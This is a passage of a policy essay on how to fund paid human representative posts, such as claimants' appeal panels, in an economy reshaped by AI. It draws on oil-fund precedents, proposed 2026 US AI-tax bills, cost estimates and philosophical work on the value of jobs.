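Norway's oil fund is worth around $2 trillion. Under a guideline, the government should spend about 3% of the fund's value a year, the return it expects after inflation. The fund lost 14% in 2022, but a government that spends a small share can withstand a bad year.

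Alaska's Permanent Fund has paid residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. During a budget crisis in 2016, the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so each person received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,000. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled the next year that dividends need the legislature's approval, like other spending. The fund was intact, and the constitution protects its capital, but residents had no secure right to the income. An endowment for representatives would need a payout rule that politicians couldn't suspend so easily.

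### A premium paid by users

If the 2,000 people who appeal each year had to pay for the panel, each would owe €200. Many of them have no income. In 2013, Britain introduced fees of up to £1,200 for bringing a case to an employment tribunal. The number of cases fell by about two thirds, and in 2017 the UK Supreme Court struck the fees down because they denied people access to justice.

Premiums are more reasonable in commercial arbitration, where companies can afford a human arbitrator if they want one. But an arbitrator who relies on fees may favour companies that use arbitration repeatedly over customers who use it once. User fees are the least suitable source of funding for the agency, because they would exclude its poorest claimants and raise the least money when the fewest people dared to complain.

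General taxation seems the best way to fund the panel, with some features of an endowment. Parliament could fix a payment of €4 a claim for five years and send it straight from the treasury, bypassing the minister's budget. An independent body could set the members' daily pay.

### Who would get the new AI money

American politicians proposed several ways of taxing or sharing AI income in 2026. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders published in June comes closest to creating a representative role. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in shares, giving a public fund a 50% stake in the leading companies. The fund could spend 5% of the shares' average market value each year on dividends to the public and on needs such as housing and health care. Sanders estimated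 the first dividends at about $1,000 a person.

A board of seven, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the fund. Sanders said the board could use the public's shareholder votes to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses. That would give the board real power, but the president could appoint allies to it. The board would also have mixed motives, because blocking a profitable product might reduce everyone's dividend. The fund's income is uncertain too, since it couldn't sell its shares and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies don't yet make a profit.

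The other proposals are mainly about income and jobs. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax digital advertising at 5%, excess profits at 50%, and AI use, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The money would go into a fund that could, among other things, retrain displaced workers. In the endorsements collected in Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), union leaders praised the bill for bringing workers "to the table", but none mentioned a paid representative.

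Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs proposed a tax on tokens that would rise with unemployment. The revenue would create work in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego's plan combines a tax on companies that automate, a 10% tax on data centres and a public jobs programme, according to KJZZ's *Arizona's Sen. Gallego unveils economic plan aimed at wage stagnation* (2026). He also wants to triple union membership by 2035, which would give more workers someone to speak for them, but their own dues would pay for most of that representation.

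AI companies have made proposals too. OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that taxes on relevant companies could finance a basic income. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the two companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that owned half of OpenAI would lose money if it regulated the company into bankruptcy. Representatives paid from such a fund would have the same conflict of interest.

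### Cheap as government, expensive as employment

The number of posts matters much more than the source of the money. The illustrative figures below assume a country roughly the size of the United States, with a $30 trillion economy and 340 million people, and a cost of $100,000 a post.

| Posts | Yearly cost | Share of output | Residents per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $10 billion | 0.03% | 3,400 |
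| 1 million | $100 billion | 0.3% | 340 |
| 16 million | $1.6 trillion | 5.3% | 21 |

With 100,000 posts, the country could put human panels in every large public agency and still have thousands of posts left for courts and company boards. If Sanders's estimate of the dividend is right, these posts would take about $29 of each person's $1,000.

Sixteen million posts would employ about one American worker in ten, roughly the share who lose their jobs in RAND's model. They would cost nearly 30% of current federal revenue, just when that revenue might be falling. The net cost would be lower, because the holders would pay tax and wouldn't need unemployment benefits. But there would be a representative for every 21 residents, and it is hard to imagine what they would all decide. No single vote would matter much if each had one on something important, but without a vote most would be representatives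 only in name.

Reserving roles can therefore keep people in charge of institutions, but it can't replace the jobs that AI takes. A government that wants to do both has to design and pay for a separate policy for each.

### Subsidising work for its other benefits

Korinek and Juelfs give a rule for when the state should pay people to work beyond what their output is worth. In simplified form, the right subsidy for an hour's work is

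subsidy = benefit to others + (true benefit to the worker − benefit she expects).

"Benefit" here excludes wages and output, and each term is measured in money. Suppose a lonely man takes a job in a library. His companionship is worth €8 an hour to his colleagues. The routine is worth €5 an hour to him, but he expects only €2. The subsidy should be 8 + (5 − 2) = €11 an hour. Without it, he might stay at home even though everyone would be better off if he worked. The rule can also result in a tax, for example on work that adds to traffic jams.

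Korinek and Juelfs are reluctant to use the rule to make benefits conditional on work. People disagree about what work is good for, so some would end up imposing their view on others. They also think society could provide the benefits of work in other ways. As evidence, they note that unemployment usually makes people miserable, while retirement on average makes them happier, although neither group has a job. Customs and institutions support retired people, who also believe they have earned their rest. Korinek and Juelfs think governments might support jobs for those who want them during a transition, but that in the long run people should receive a basic income whether they work or not.

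In *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI*, Susskind (2023) separates two problems that a society without enough work would face. People would need an income, and some would also need a new source of meaning. A basic income would directly solve only the first, while a job guarantee might solve both if work is what gives people's lives meaning.

There is some evidence that it does. In the 1930s, researchers studied the Austrian village of Marienthal after its flax mill closed and three quarters of families had nobody in work. Villagers borrowed fewer library books, walked more slowly and dropped out of political parties. Later studies found that unemployment substantially reduces well-being, even after allowing for the lost income. The drop in party membership is especially relevant here, because people who have withdrawn from politics are unlikely to defend their representatives.

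But when researchers asked people in 17 advanced economies what gave their lives meaning, only 25% mentioned their work. Susskind also points out that all this evidence comes from societies organised around jobs, and that people might find meaning elsewhere if most of them had no job. He concludes that the link between work and meaning depends on the person, the job and the period.

Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, in *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, reach a similar conclusion about four benefits of work: income, excellence, community and meaning in life. If people had money to live on, they could get the other three from sport, friendship, religion or art. The fifth benefit is contributing to society, which requires doing something that other people need. If robots built all the houses, people could still build one for fun, but they would be playing a game of "housebuilding",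 because anyone who needed a house would ask the robots. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns doubt that contribution would matter as much once people no longer depended on each other's work. They expect some care work to remain, because a machine could feed a child without being able to love her.

Representation may be another exception. If claimants are owed an accountable human judge, or need people in office to protect their influence, the person in that role contributes something a machine can't. But she does so only if she has a real effect, and the government can't get more of this contribution just by adding seats.

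### Whether a post kept as a job can carry authority

Suppose an appeals panel refuses a man's claim, and he asks why three people had the power to do that. If he is told that he was owed a hearing before people who could answer for the decision, he has some reason to accept the result. Being told that the panel members needed jobs gives him no reason to accept it, and might even make him angry, since he needs a job too.

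A representative can still care about her salary. Many judges and MPs couldn't afford to work for nothing, and voters don't think less of their authority for it. The post's purpose matters, rather than the holder's reason for applying. One test is whether Parliament would keep the post if the person in it already had a comfortable income. Juries would pass, because nobody thinks they exist to pay jurors $50 a day, but the firemen on diesel locomotives would probably have failed.

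A seat on the claimants' panel could still do its holder a lot of good. A member who has been ill for years might gain confidence and friends, which the agency can welcome. But if people's need for the job determined who was chosen or how many seats there were, the panel would put its members' interests ahead of the claimants'. Colleagues would also hesitate to remove a member who never read the files if she depended on the job for her livelihood.

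Needing the salary can also make a representative less independent. In an economy with few other jobs, she might have no work to go back to if she lost her seat, so even a mild threat to her pay could keep her quiet. A basic income would make it easier for her to vote against the people who pay her. If Parliament also wants to create jobs, it would do better to do so in parks, child care or housing, where the person who gets the job doesn't gain power over anyone's benefits.
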